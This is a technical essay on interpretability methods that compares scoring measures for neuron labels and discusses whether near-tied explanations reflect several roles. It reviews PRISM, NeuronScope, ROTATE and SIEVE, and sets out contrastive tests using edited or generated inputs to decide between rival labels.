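ImRoU = sum over pictures of (hits − r × label area × firing area / picture area) / union

ImRoU counts a label's hits, the cells it covers where the neuron fires, and subtracts a fraction r of the hits expected by chance. If a neuron fires in 14 of a picture's 49 cells and a label covers 21, chance alone would produce 6 hits. With 7 actual hits and the usual setting of r = 0.75, the result is 7 − 0.75 × 6 = 2.5. A scene label covers the whole picture, so all its hits are expected by chance and only a quarter of them count. A final step divides by the best possible score for the neuron, which doesn't affect the ranking of its labels. With ImRoU, the same search used scene labels for 181 neurons, and three scene labels for only five.

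ImRoU can break the earlier tie between "bed" and "bedroom", which both had an IoU of 0.25. Suppose all the beds are in the bedroom pictures and these pictures have similar proportions of bed and firing. Before the final step, "bed" then scores 0.093 and "bedroom" 0.063. The tie breaks because ImRoU is based on the assumption that neurons respond to things rather than settings. This is often reasonable, but ImRoU would penalise the correct label for a neuron that fires in one corner of a picture because the room is a bedroom. The strength of the penalty is also a matter of judgement. At r = 1, every scene label would score zero, however the neuron behaved.

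### Ties that remain under every measure

A better measure therefore removes some ties, such as recall's tie between "string instrument" and "musical instrument". Correlation can also break some ties in IoU because it takes account of how strongly the neuron fires. In the example with six locations, concepts c1 and c3 have the same number of hits and extras, so they tie on IoU, precision, recall, F1 and accuracy, which depend only on these counts. But if the activation is 9 at location 2, which only c1 covers, and 4 at location 3, which only c3 covers, c1 has the higher correlation.

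No measure can separate labels that hold for exactly the same inputs in the dataset. Every measure in the common form starts from the same two lists, so two labels with identical lists get identical scores. The two formulas about ball pits and dining rooms, for example, would remain tied under correlation or ImRoU.

If the lists differ in only a few entries, a measure could widen the gap by giving those entries extra weight, but this would add no evidence. For the neuron that responds to houses and roofs, the choice of formula would still rest on a few pictures of outdoor garages and manufactured homes. To get more evidence, a researcher has to find or make more inputs on which the two formulas disagree.

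## Do several good explanations mean that the neuron has several roles?

The best formula for neuron 56 in ResNet18 is "(table OR chair) AND dining room". La Rosa and Gilpin also labelled this neuron with CLIP-Dissect, which reduces each picture to one activation and picks the concept that correlates most closely with those activations. The top label was the inside of an inn, and the other two in the top three were the inside of a hunting lodge and a hotel breakfast area.

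Such a list may mean that the neuron has several roles, each described by a different label. Or the neuron may have one role, and the labels are alternative descriptions of it that can't be told apart using the pictures. The second reading is more likely here, because inns, hunting lodges and breakfast areas all have tables and chairs set out for meals. But the list alone doesn't show which reading is right, and La Rosa and Gilpin remark that it would be unclear how the three concepts relate, if at all.

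If the neuron has several roles, researchers should report all the labels together. If it has only one, listing several labels would imply roles it doesn't have, so researchers should collect more evidence instead.

La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that when formulas with very different concepts have equal or similar scores, the neuron may encode several parallel relationships, or a more complex one, that the permitted formulas can't fully express. They don't test this.

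### Do the rivals cover the same firing locations?

The existing data allow a first check. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 locations, and concepts A and B each hit 40 of them with 20 extras. Both score 40/120, or 0.333. The tie doesn't show whether A and B hit the same 40 locations, but joining them with OR and with AND does:

| Hits of A and B | Extras of A and B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
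| all different | all different | 80/140 = 0.571 | 0/100 = 0 |
| 20 shared | all different | 60/140 = 0.429 | 20/100 = 0.200 |
| the same 40 | all different | 40/140 = 0.286 | 40/100 = 0.400 |
| the same 40 | the same 20 | 40/120 = 0.333 | 40/120 = 0.333 |

If the hits are all different, A and B account for separate parts of the firing, and OR raises the score to 0.571. Two separate roles would give this result. If A and B hit the same 40 locations but have different extras, OR lowers the score because it adds B's extras without adding any hits, while AND raises it by removing all the extras. The neuron then seems to respond where both concepts are present, or to something else found in those places.

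If the extras coincide as well, neither operator changes the score, because A and B hold at exactly the same locations.

A rise in IoU when two concepts are joined with OR is weak evidence on its own, because the second concept may need very few new hits to raise the score. In the example, B adds 20 new extras, so seven new hits are enough. The other 33 of its 40 hits could be the same as A's. A concept that often appears beside the thing the neuron responds to could easily supply seven new hits. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. It would therefore help to report, along with the joined formula's score, how many firing locations each rival covers that the other doesn't.

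We can sometimes do part of the check without the data. For neuron 39 in ResNet18, the optimal search returned "(pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool", with a score of 0.0466, and beam search returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with 0.0435. Both formulas include pillows, but pixels on a pool table or in a swimming pool are hardly ever on a bed too, so the rest of each formula must cover a different part of the firing. A formula that covered everything these two cover would need five concepts, and the search allowed only three.

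### How a length limit produces ties

Suppose a neuron has five roles that never overlap, and that the matching concept for each role has 20 hits and 10 extras. There are ten ways to join three of the five concepts with OR, and each formula scores 60/130, or 0.462. If the search is limited to three concepts, it returns one of these ten tied formulas, and a reader can't learn about the other two roles from it. Raising the limit to five removes the tie, because the formula that joins all five concepts scores 100/150, or 0.667.

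Ties of this kind do come from real roles, as La Rosa and Gilpin suggest, but they arise only if the roles are about equally common. A neuron can therefore have several roles without any near-ties between its formulas. If the five concepts have 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 hits, and each has half as many extras as hits, the best three-concept formula scores 80/140, or 0.571. The next best replaces a concept with 20 hits by one with 10 and scores 70/135, or 0.519, which is 9% lower. At a tolerance of 5%, the near-optimal set contains only the best formula, which leaves out two of the five roles.

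Longer formulas don't always help, because the usual rules also require building them from left to right. Suppose a neuron fires at 50 locations on dining-room tables and 50 on office desks. It is silent at 20 other locations on dining-room tables, 20 on office desks, 80 on tables elsewhere and 80 on desks elsewhere.

| Formula | Hits | Extras | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (table AND dining room) OR desk | 100 | 120 | 0.455 |
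| (desk AND office) OR table | 100 | 120 | 0.455 |
| (table AND dining room) OR (desk AND office) | 100 | 40 | 0.714 |

The first two formulas tie, and each describes one role correctly but makes the other too broad. The third describes both roles correctly, but the left-to-right rule would exclude it even with a limit of four. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore expect that capturing parallel relationships would require both longer formulas and a looser rule for building them, and they accept that the results would be harder to read. Returning several formulas within a tolerance would also show readers that something was missing, but they would have to work out how the formulas fit together.

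### One role that looks like several

A neuron can have different hits for each concept and still have one role, because the list of concepts may lack the one that covers them all. The neuron for vertical rails, with its formula about cradles, buses and fire escapes, would pass the overlap check for separate roles. Neuron 39 might pass it too, but pool tables, swimming pools and made-up beds are all broad surfaces in one colour with a clear edge, and the neuron may respond to surfaces like that. Joining the concepts with OR would raise the score whether the neuron had one role or several.

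The number of roles also depends on how finely we divide concepts. A neuron that fires for violins and guitars has two roles if we treat them as separate concepts, but one if we group them as "string instruments". A neuron is polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated concepts, and someone has to judge which concepts are related because scores don't determine this.

### Methods that allow several labels

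Some researchers give each neuron several labels from the start. Their methods divide up different things.

In Clustered Compositional Explanations (2023), the oldest of the four discussed here, La Rosa and colleagues cluster a neuron's non-zero activations into ranges of strength, then search for the best formula for each range. In their early experiments, the network used several ranges to make its decisions.

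For language models, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) divides the text excerpts. PRISM, which appeared in June 2025, works as follows:

1. Rank excerpts of up to 512 tokens by the neuron's mean activation, and take 1,000 spread evenly across the top 1%.
2. Convert each excerpt to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a second language model.
3. Sort the excerpts into five clusters by similarity of meaning.
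4. Give a language model the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and have it write a label.

Spreading the sample across the top 1% matters because one role might supply all of the very highest activations.

In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026), GPT-4o first writes long draft explanations of a neuron from its top excerpts, including every pattern that seems plausible. It then splits the drafts into single statements of the form "This neuron activates when ...". A clustering program groups statements with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o rewrites each remaining statement in up to five rounds, with eight attempts per round, to improve the correlation between predicted and real activations.

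*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, April 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that divides a neuron's weights into parts without using any text. A neuron's weights form a direction in the model's internal space, and multiplying this direction by the model's output matrix gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. *Kurtosis* measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. When the kurtosis of these numbers is high, the direction is tied strongly to a few tokens and hardly at all to the rest.

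To check that kurtosis is related to single concepts, Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that earlier research had matched to one concept each. The median one had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model, and 95% in another. ROTATE therefore starts from the neuron's weights w and looks for a nearby direction v that minimises

1 − cos(w, v) − λ log(1 + kurtosis of v)

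The first part of the formula penalises moving away from the neuron, the last part rewards high kurtosis, and λ sets the balance between them. The method then masks the tokens that contributed most and searches again, so the next direction has to involve other tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues call these directions *vocabulary channels*, and a language model describes each one from its top tokens and excerpts.

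| | What it divides | Labels per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| La Rosa and colleagues | activations, by strength | one per range of activations |
| *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* | excerpts, by meaning | always 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | statements in draft explanations | 2.2 to 5.5 on average |
| Avrahamy and colleagues | weights, by token | 50 channels per set of weights |

### Would a neuron with one role get one label?

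Three of the four methods fix the number of labels in advance, so a neuron with one role gets as many labels as a neuron with five. Counting the labels therefore can't show how many roles a neuron has.

With Clustered Compositional Explanations, the invented neuron that responds more strongly to violins than to guitars could get "violin" for its highest activation range and "guitar" for a lower one. If a neuron had two unrelated roles of equal strength, the activations for both would fall in the same range and get a single formula. The method shows how the best label changes with activation strength, but it doesn't separate roles. In some ranges the search only converges on a default formula, and La Rosa and colleagues call these activations unspecialised.

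They also propose a check called *label masking*. They hide everything in a picture except the regions the label covers, run the network again, and compare the new activations with the old ones. This could expose a label that names only the surroundings of what the neuron responds to, but it couldn't show that "violin" and "guitar" belong to one role, because each would activate the neuron by itself.

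PRISM addresses this problem by averaging the similarity in meaning between each pair of the five labels. A neuron whose labels are all alike counts as having one role. This worked in one of the paper's examples, where nearly all five labels were about units of time.

The method may fail when a neuron responds to a word that appears in many kinds of text. Step 2 represents the meaning of a whole excerpt, which can be several hundred words long, but the neuron may respond to only one of those words. If a neuron fires on the word "a", its top excerpts could include recipes, match reports and hotel reviews, and the clustering would probably sort them by topic. The labelling model is instructed to focus on the marked tokens, which should help, but it receives only one cluster at a time.

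One of the main examples in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* is open to this objection. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single role. PRISM's labels for it include numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. The neuron may well have several roles. But people often use phrases like "a week" and "two hours" when they write about their experiences, so a neuron that responds only to articles and number words could also receive all three labels.

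As a control, the researchers compared the labels of each neuron or SAE feature with five labels taken at random from other units. In three of the four groups they studied, labels for the same unit were clearly more alike than the random ones. In the fourth group, the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, they were often hardly more alike. The control shows how much unrelated labels differ, but we would also need to know how much labels differ for a neuron with one known role.

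One of the paper's co-authors labelled the clusters for six neurons or features without seeing PRISM's labels, then rated how varied each set was. The ratings agreed well with PRISM's scores, according to the paper. But the co-author saw the same clusters as the labelling model, so this comparison also can't show whether the clustering had split a single role by topic.

The number of labels does vary in NeuronScope, but the method clusters statements about the neuron, and two similar statements are enough to form a cluster. If GPT-4o describes one role at three levels of generality, the neuron can end up with three labels. This seems to have happened to neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier method described it as responding to the names of certain American cities, including Rolla, Auburn, Pullman and Stillwater, often near a mention of a university. Liu and colleagues give it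 three labels:

- the word "Rolla" anywhere in the text
- towns and cities linked to notable institutions, events or characteristics
- any town, city or populated place in the world

An excerpt about the university in Rolla fits all three. The overlap check also works for phrases if we count excerpts instead of locations. Here, each label covers everything that the previous one covers. The labels are competing descriptions of how general one role is, like "2000" and "2000 and 2001". Liu and colleagues nevertheless mark them in different colours as three separate meanings.

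A neuron in layer 10 has three labels: "traits" as a defining feature, "common" as a shared attribute, and shared features or common traits in general. The third label covers most of what the other two describe.

The method can also lose a role. For neuron 8893 in layer 5, the first draft explanation was about calculation, with words such as "calculate" and "compute", and two of the statements split from it are also about calculation. The six final labels describe comments, the "#" and "+" symbols, and faulty or unfinished code, but none mentions calculation. The two statements may have been wrong, but the paper gives no reason for dropping them.

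Liu and colleagues studied the 200 neurons that fired most often in each layer. These neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 labels in Llama, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Llama's neurons may have about twice as many roles, or GPT-4o may have written longer or more varied drafts for them, which would increase the number of labels without any difference in the neurons. The paper includes no neurons with a single known role, so we can't tell how many labels such a neuron would get.

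ROTATE runs for 50 rounds on every set of weights. A neuron that responds only to dogs could give a channel for "dog" and "puppy" in one round, and another for "hound" and "canine" after the method masks the first pair. So two channels with different tokens may belong to one role. But Avrahamy and colleagues report that the method finds the same channels from different random starting points, so the channels at least reflect something stable in the weights.

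A fair test of all these methods would use units whose number of roles is known. Some are easy to find. For example, each output neuron of an image classifier stands for one class. Adding the weights of two output neurons for unrelated classes, such as teapots and tractors, would give a direction with two known roles. A method that can count roles should return one label, or several with the same meaning, for the teapot neuron and two distinct labels for the combined direction.

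### Do the additional labels predict anything?

Even without such a test, we can ask whether the second and third labels predict anything that the first doesn't. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tests each label by having a language model write ten texts that match it. The score is the AUROC for telling these texts from random ones by the neuron's activation, so a useless label should score about 0.5. The researchers tested about 60 neurons or SAE features in each of four models:

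| | GPT-2 XL, neurons | Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | GPT-2 Small, SAE features | Gemma 2, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average of all five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Average of the other four | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Single label from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The third row follows from the two above it. The paper compares its best label with the earlier method's only label and concludes that several labels describe a neuron more accurately. But the best of five scores will usually be higher than a single score, even if all five labels are useless. In the paper's own control, where GPT-2 XL's neurons were given other neurons' labels, the average score was 0.52 but the best of five was 0.65, slightly higher than the 0.64 for the earlier method's real labels.

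PRISM's best labels for GPT-2 XL, at 0.85, are still much better than the best random ones, so the clustering does find something. The other four labels are better evidence of whether a neuron has several roles, because they should all score well above 0.5 if each describes a real role. In GPT-2 XL they average 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the random labels, which suggests that some of them describe something real. In Llama they average 0.47, which is no better than chance. So although Llama's neurons had the most varied labels, on average only one label in five was useful, and much of the variety may come from bad labels.

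In NeuronScope, rewriting the labels raised their average correlation with the real activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. The only full comparison is between the method with and without this step, which does not change the number of labels. The improvement therefore shows that the labels became better worded, but not whether there are too many of them.

A high score for every label can be evidence against separate roles. Suppose a neuron has five equally common roles that never overlap, and each of its five labels describes one role perfectly. On text where all the roles are rare, each label has a correlation of only about 1/√5, or 0.45, with the neuron's activations, because it misses four fifths of the firing. Liu and colleagues report an average of 5.05 labels per neuron for layer 5 of Llama, with an average correlation of 0.508. This is above 0.45, which suggests that some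 of the labels overlap, as the three about towns do. But it isn't conclusive, because neurons with fewer labels can have higher correlations and may raise the average. It is also unclear what text the scores come from. The paper's main formula scores each label only on its own group of excerpts, which would remove the 0.45 limit, while an appendix describes one held-out set.

Optimising the score can also make a label too specific. For another neuron in layer 10, the earlier method's label was about words that join things together, such as "series", "combo" and "succession". One of the new labels is about the word "combo" when it refers to pairing Rabadon and Void Staff, two items from a video game. This label probably comes from a single excerpt about the game, and it more likely describes an example of the first label than a separate role.

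Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two layers of Gemma 2 2B. A language model wrote 40 texts that matched a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more, at the 5% level. Average pass rates were between 46% and 71%, depending on the layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The baseline is surprisingly high for a 5% test, probably because text about almost any specific topic differs from neutral text in ways that can affect a neuron. Even allowing for this, many of the channels match something that the neuron responds to.

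They also removed one channel at a time from a neuron's weights by subtracting their component in the channel's direction. This lowered the neuron's activation on some examples and preserved it on others. Of the four methods' results, this is the best evidence that different labels can describe different parts of one neuron, because if two channels were two names for the same thing, removing one should affect the neuron's activation on the examples of both.

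But even this test doesn't show that the parts are unrelated. In the invented dog neuron, removing the channel for "hound" might reduce the response to texts about hounds and leave the response to puppies mostly intact, but the neuron would still have only one role in the ordinary sense.

When Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channel descriptions into one description per neuron, it won two to three times as often as descriptions from two other methods that use the most activating text. This ratio leaves out ties, so it would be the same for a method that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 25% as for one that wins 24% and loses 10%. A combined description may also win either because it covers several roles or because it covers one role in more detail.

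### Would SAE features remove the problem?

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to solve the problem of neurons with several roles by giving researchers features to label instead. If a feature had only one role, a near-tie between two labels for it would have to come from the wording, the list of concepts or a lack of evidence.

PRISM's results offer some support for this approach. Of the four groups tested, the SAE features of Gemma 2 had the most similar labels within each set of five, in every layer, as we would expect if each feature had only one role. However, these labels also predicted activations worse than those of any other group, and they may be alike because they are all vague.

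The paper concludes that its labels are more reliable for neurons than for SAE features, but its measure may underrate the feature labels. As printed, the formula gives no credit when a matching text and a random text produce equal activations. SAE features have zero activation on most text, so many comparisons could be between two zeros, and each would count against the label. This could explain why the average for Gemma 2 was 0.43, below the score of about 0.5 that useless labels should get. Counting ties as half would make the comparison fairer.

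La Rosa and Gilpin point out that an autoencoder can show that a layer recognises tables, chairs and rooms, but not which neuron recognises which. Labelling SAE features therefore doesn't explain what neuron 56 does unless we also connect those features back to the neuron.

As a comparison for ROTATE, Avrahamy and colleagues explained each neuron using the descriptions of the SAE features whose directions were most similar to its weights. Between 33% and 49% of these descriptions passed the test with matching and non-matching texts, a smaller share than for ROTATE's channels in every layer. Part of the gap could come from how the descriptions were written, so the team also described the SAE features with the same procedure as the channels. That made little difference, which suggests that the features themselves don't divide up the neuron's behaviour very well.

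Underdetermination remains in any case, since "Dart code" and "programming syntax" were rival labels for a single SAE feature.

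## Which new inputs can decide between competing explanations?

The two labels for the chest X-ray neuron, "lung opacity" and "hospital markings", tie because opacities and markings mostly appear together in the probing images. An X-ray with an opacity and no markings could break the tie, since the neuron should fire if "lung opacity" is right and not fire if "hospital markings" is right. A test on inputs like this is called a *contrastive test*.

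### Four groups of inputs

Before measuring anything, the researcher writes down what each label predicts and which activations will count as firing, for example those that would be in the top 1% on the probing dataset. The inputs then fall into four groups, depending on which of the labels hold:

| | Opacity and markings | Opacity only | Markings only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If "lung opacity" is right | fires | fires | silent | silent |
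| If "hospital markings" is right | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| If the neuron needs both | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| If either is enough | fires | fires | fires | silent |

The labels disagree only in the two middle columns, but the outer columns are useful checks. If the neuron is silent on the new X-rays with both features, these probably lack something that the old ones had. If it fires on X-rays with neither feature, it responds to something that the labels don't mention. Either result could mean that both labels are wrong.

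A safer way to tell whether the neuron responds to opacities or markings is to change one thing in one X-ray, by covering the markings or adding them to a picture of clear lungs. The neuron might respond to the cover itself, so each X-ray that keeps its markings visible should have a patch of the same size over an empty area. Comparing X-rays from two hospitals would also separate opacities from markings, but the hospitals probably differ in their scanners and patients too.

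When one label is a broader version of the other, no input fits only the narrower one. Every violin is a string instrument, for example, so a test of "violin" against "string instrument" depends on guitars, cellos and other inputs that fit only the broader label.

Random inputs are a poor source of disagreements. If two labels agree on 98% of inputs, they will disagree on about 20 of 1,000 random inputs, and the other 980 can't help decide between them. Most of those 20 may also be of one kind. If only one disagreement in 20 is an X-ray with markings and clear lungs, finding ten such X-rays would take about 10,000 random ones.

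### How much ten inputs can show

Suppose the neuron fires on 80% of X-rays with both features and 10% of X-rays with neither. If "lung opacity" is right, it should also fire on about 80% of the X-rays that show only an opacity. If "hospital markings" is right, it should fire on about 10% of them. The researcher measures ten such X-rays, and the neuron fires on seven. To compare the labels, we divide the probability of this result under one by its probability under the other:

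(0.8 / 0.1)⁷ × (0.2 / 0.9)³ ≈ 23,000

Each firing multiplies the odds of "lung opacity" over "hospital markings" by eight, and each silence divides them by 4.5. Seven firings and three silences therefore multiply the odds by about 23,000. A doctor who thought "hospital markings" ten times more likely before the test should now think "lung opacity" about 2,300 times more likely.

The calculation assumes that the ten X-rays are independent. Ten edited versions of one patient's X-ray would be closer to a single observation, and a single firing favours "lung opacity" by only 8 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the rates of 80% and 10% are right and apply to the new X-rays.

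The ratio compares only two labels. A third explanation, that the neuron responds to pale patches of any kind and fires on 70% of these X-rays, fits the result slightly better than "lung opacity" does. The ratio can also hide a failure of both labels. If the neuron fired on four of the ten X-rays, the ratio would be about 2 to 1 in favour of "hospital markings", which looks like a near-tie. But four or fewer firings would occur only 0.6% of the time if "lung opacity" were right, and four or more would occur only 1.3% of the time if "hospital markings" were right. It is reasonable to conclude that neither label describes the neuron well.

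Researchers don't have to fix the number of inputs in advance. If "lung opacity" is right, they will need about four X-rays on average to reach a ratio of 100 to 1. If "hospital markings" is right, at most 1% of tests will ever reach 100 to 1 in favor of "lung opacity", however long they continue. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* develops tests that can also be stopped at any point, but they switch SAE features off instead of comparing labels on new inputs. When researchers test many features at once, a few will pass by luck, so Khera's framework also limits the share of discoveries that are false.

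### Edited pictures and sentences

In 2020, Mu and Andreas made an early kind of edited input, which they called "copy-paste" examples. They chose a neuron that contributes strongly to one of the network's answers, read its formula, and changed an input by hand to activate or silence the neuron. One neuron that contributes to the answer "clean room" also fires for ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron, which contributes to "swimming hole", fires for water that isn't blue, and colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto".

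The blue-water edit is close to a contrastive test because it changes a property that one formula includes and a simpler formula about water would not. But Mu and Andreas report the network's prediction, not the neuron's activation before and after the edit. The prediction depends on all 512 neurons in the layer, and others may also respond to the water's colour.

They used the same approach on the network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The formula for one of its neurons is mainly about the word "nobody" in the second sentence. They took a pair whose first sentence is about three women preparing a meal and changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The first sentence neither confirms nor rules out the new one, but the network classified the pair as a contradiction. This mistake is expected if the neuron responds to the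 word rather than to its meaning in the sentence.

The success of a single edit can depend on details that neither label mentions. Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the pasted pieces and found that the network kept its original answer if a piece was too small. The igloo was fairly reliable, but a street scene meant to produce the answer "fire escape" was less so. The blue water changed the answers of many of the other networks they tried, but the igloo changed none. A contrastive test therefore needs several edited inputs in each group, with the piece in different places.

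### Pictures generated from a label

Editing pictures by hand takes time, but a text-to-image model can produce hundreds of new ones from a label. *LINE* (2026), which also generates images for concepts, points out that natural datasets isolating a single concept are hard to find.

*CoSy* turns this into a standard test. It uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of the label, then compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. The score is the AUROC for telling the two sets apart by activation. The researchers checked the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. The correct labels scored 0.98 on ResNet18 and 0.99 on DenseNet161, while randomly chosen labels scored 0.47 and 0.44.

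This is good evidence that the test can reject an unrelated label, but near-ties are harder. If a model draws "a bed", it will usually draw a bedroom around it, so the label "bed" could score very high for a neuron that responds to bedrooms. The choice of prompt partly determines whether a picture fits both labels or only one, because a close-up of a bed leaves out most of the room. The researchers found that prompts for close-ups worked well for collections of objects, and that general prompts such as "photo of" were better for scenes.

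The most direct comparison of two labels for one neuron comes from Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. Their method, SIEVE, works as follows:

1. Keep only neurons whose strong activations stand out clearly from their typical ones, and take the 20 pictures that activate each neuron most.
2. Crop these pictures to the region where the neuron is most active, and sort the crops into clusters by similarity.
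3. Use CLIP to choose the two best-fitting concepts for each cluster.
4. Generate new pictures of each concept and count the share that activate the neuron above its top 1% threshold on the probing dataset. This share is the *activation rate*.

For neuron 162 in a ResNet18, both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" seemed to fit the pictures that activated it most. On newly generated pictures, the activation rate was 0.26 for beards and 0.98 for curly coats. Ji and colleagues conclude that the beard label may be incorrect and that the coat label is confirmed.

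The pictures favour curly coats, but beards also activated the neuron about 26 times as often as ordinary pictures, only about 1% of which pass the threshold. Some of the generated beards may have been curly, or the neuron may respond to several kinds of dense hair. Pictures of straight beards, curly beards and smooth-coated dogs would help distinguish these possibilities. SIEVE doesn't generate them, because it tests each label only on pictures where that label is supposed to hold, so a label that is too narrow can still get a perfect score.

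SIEVE's filtering inflates its average results. Its labels for one layer of ResNet50 had a mean activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for labels from CLIP-Dissect. But SIEVE computes the mean, discards every label below it, and then computes the mean again. With four labels at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, that alone would raise the mean from 50% to 70%. Discarding bad labels is useful in practice, but it doesn't improve the ones that remain. When Ji and colleagues left out the verification step, the mean was 72.87%, which is still higher than CLIP-Dissect's, though part of the remaining difference may come from skipping neurons that have no clear preference.

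### Texts written from a label

For language models, He and colleagues test a label by giving only that label to another language model and having it write ten sentences that should activate the feature. A sentence succeeds if the feature's highest activation on it is more than half of the feature's recorded maximum. On 300 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 58.4% of the sentences written from SAEExplainer's labels succeeded, versus 33.9% of those written from the default Neuronpedia labels.

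They also show how the labels for two features changed over three stages of training:

| Feature | Label, shortened | Successful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | naval ships and their specifications | 0 of 10 |
| Ships | shipbuilding and naval history, especially ship classes and their fates | 8 of 10 |
| Ships | shipbuilding and commissioning, especially for the Royal Navy, with cancellations and fates | 10 of 10 |
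| HTML | HTML tags and their attributes | 0 of 10 |
| HTML | the opening tag for a table footnote | 0 of 10 |
| HTML | the opening and closing tags for superscript | 10 of 10 |

Ten sentences about naval ships didn't activate the first feature strongly, so "naval ships and their specifications" is wrong as a general description. As with the Dart label, the ten successes are weaker evidence than these failures, because a sentence about a cancelled Royal Navy ship mentions several things at once and the feature may respond to only one of them. Sentences about cancelled French ships and about Royal Navy ships in active service would show whether the navy or the cancellation matters. The table footnote is a warning that a more specific label isn't necessarily better.

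The feature with the rival labels about film titles and verbs leaves a similar gap. A sentence listing invented films with "Hates" in their titles produced an activation of 12.44, more than four times the recorded maximum. A sentence about an analyst who "checks", "signs" and "sends" produced zero, which rules out third-person verbs in general. But the feature might respond to the word "Hates" anywhere, or only when it has a capital letter. Nobody can tell from these two sentences, because neither uses the word outside a film title. Four short inputs would go further:

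| | In a film title | In an ordinary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| With "hates" | a film called *She Hates Paris* | She hates Paris. |
| With another verb | a film called *She Leaves Paris* | She leaves Paris. |

Choosing labels by how strongly their texts activate a feature can also make them too narrow. He and colleagues picked training examples from sets of two to ten candidate labels. With more candidates, more of the generated sentences succeeded, but the labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. They attribute this trade-off to selecting for the highest activation, which favours narrower labels and loses some of the feature's broader meaning.

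### Looking for counterexamples

A language model that writes sentences from a label will mostly produce typical examples. But a broad label is more likely to fail on *hard negatives*, which are inputs that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose negative sentences by their similarity to other sentences, and report that close negatives expose wrong labels more effectively. They also find that existing labels tend to be too broad.

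A negative example about gardening can't count against the label "programming syntax" for the feature that seems to respond to Dart, because the label also predicts no activation there. A JavaScript excerpt that doesn't activate the feature does count against it. Hard negatives like this one reveal labels that are too broad, but they have the opposite weakness to texts written from a label. They can't reveal a label that is too narrow, because it correctly predicts that they won't activate the feature. To detect a label that is too narrow, the researcher needs activating examples that the label doesn't cover.

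Sometimes the competing explanations are a property and the words that usually accompany it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue on theoretical grounds that features others have described as responding to reasoning may instead respond to cues that regularly appear in reasoning texts. They test the features by inserting tokens into the input and by using a language model to find counterexamples. In terms of the four groups, a recipe with "therefore" and "let me check" added has the words without the reasoning, while a chain of deductions that avoids these phrases has only the reasoning.

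Researchers can also let an AI agent choose the inputs. Ji and colleagues describe MAIA (2024) as combining software tools to run repeated experiments on neurons in vision models. SAGE (2026) is an agent for SAE features. Meng and colleagues describe this kind of system as proposing, testing and refining explanations against activations.

An agent can choose each input after seeing the last result, which is an advantage over a fixed set of inputs. If curly coats activate a neuron, it can try curly wigs. But if it tests only examples of its current label and stops once they activate the neuron, it will keep labels that are too narrow, as SIEVE can. Researchers could make its experiments contrastive by giving it two rival labels and asking for inputs on which the labels predict different activations. They should still test the winning label on fresh inputs, as with any concept that the data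 suggested.

### When the new inputs mislead

Generated pictures can affect a network in ways that photographs don't. *CoSy* found that generated pictures of a class activated its output neuron slightly more than photographs did, though the two distributions overlapped heavily. A contrastive test can reduce this problem by using the same generator for all four groups, so that any general effect of generated pictures is present in each. CoSy compares generated pictures with photographs, so its comparison doesn't control for that effect.

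The problem is worse when the generator depicts the subject poorly. Ji and colleagues found that SIEVE's mean activation rate fell from 84.40% on a network trained on ordinary scenes to 75.45% on one trained on satellite images. CLIP-Dissect's fell from 56.90% to 43.16%. The generated pictures differed from real aerial images in viewpoint and texture, so a low activation rate could mean either that the label is wrong or that the pictures are poor examples of it. Generated X-rays may well have the same problem, which is another reason to edit real ones.

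Contrastive tests also need a control when researchers report only the strongest activation from several attempts, because such a search can raise the response to any input. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) described the preferences of monkey visual neurons in words and tested the descriptions on computer models of those neurons. They generated pictures from each description, then rotated, resized and moved them to get the strongest response. As a control, they ran the same search on random photographs. For V4, a middle stage of the visual system, the best generated picture reached the top 5% of responses to natural images in 96.1% of 205 neurons. The random photographs did so in 8.8%.

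Lad and colleagues tested one description of what activates each neuron, so their results don't show whether a rival description would have done as well. They also noticed that generated pictures can vary too little. One neuron responded to eye-like shapes on any background colour, but the generated pictures did not fully capture this. A test with too few backgrounds could not distinguish "eye-like shape" from "eye-like shape on brown skin".

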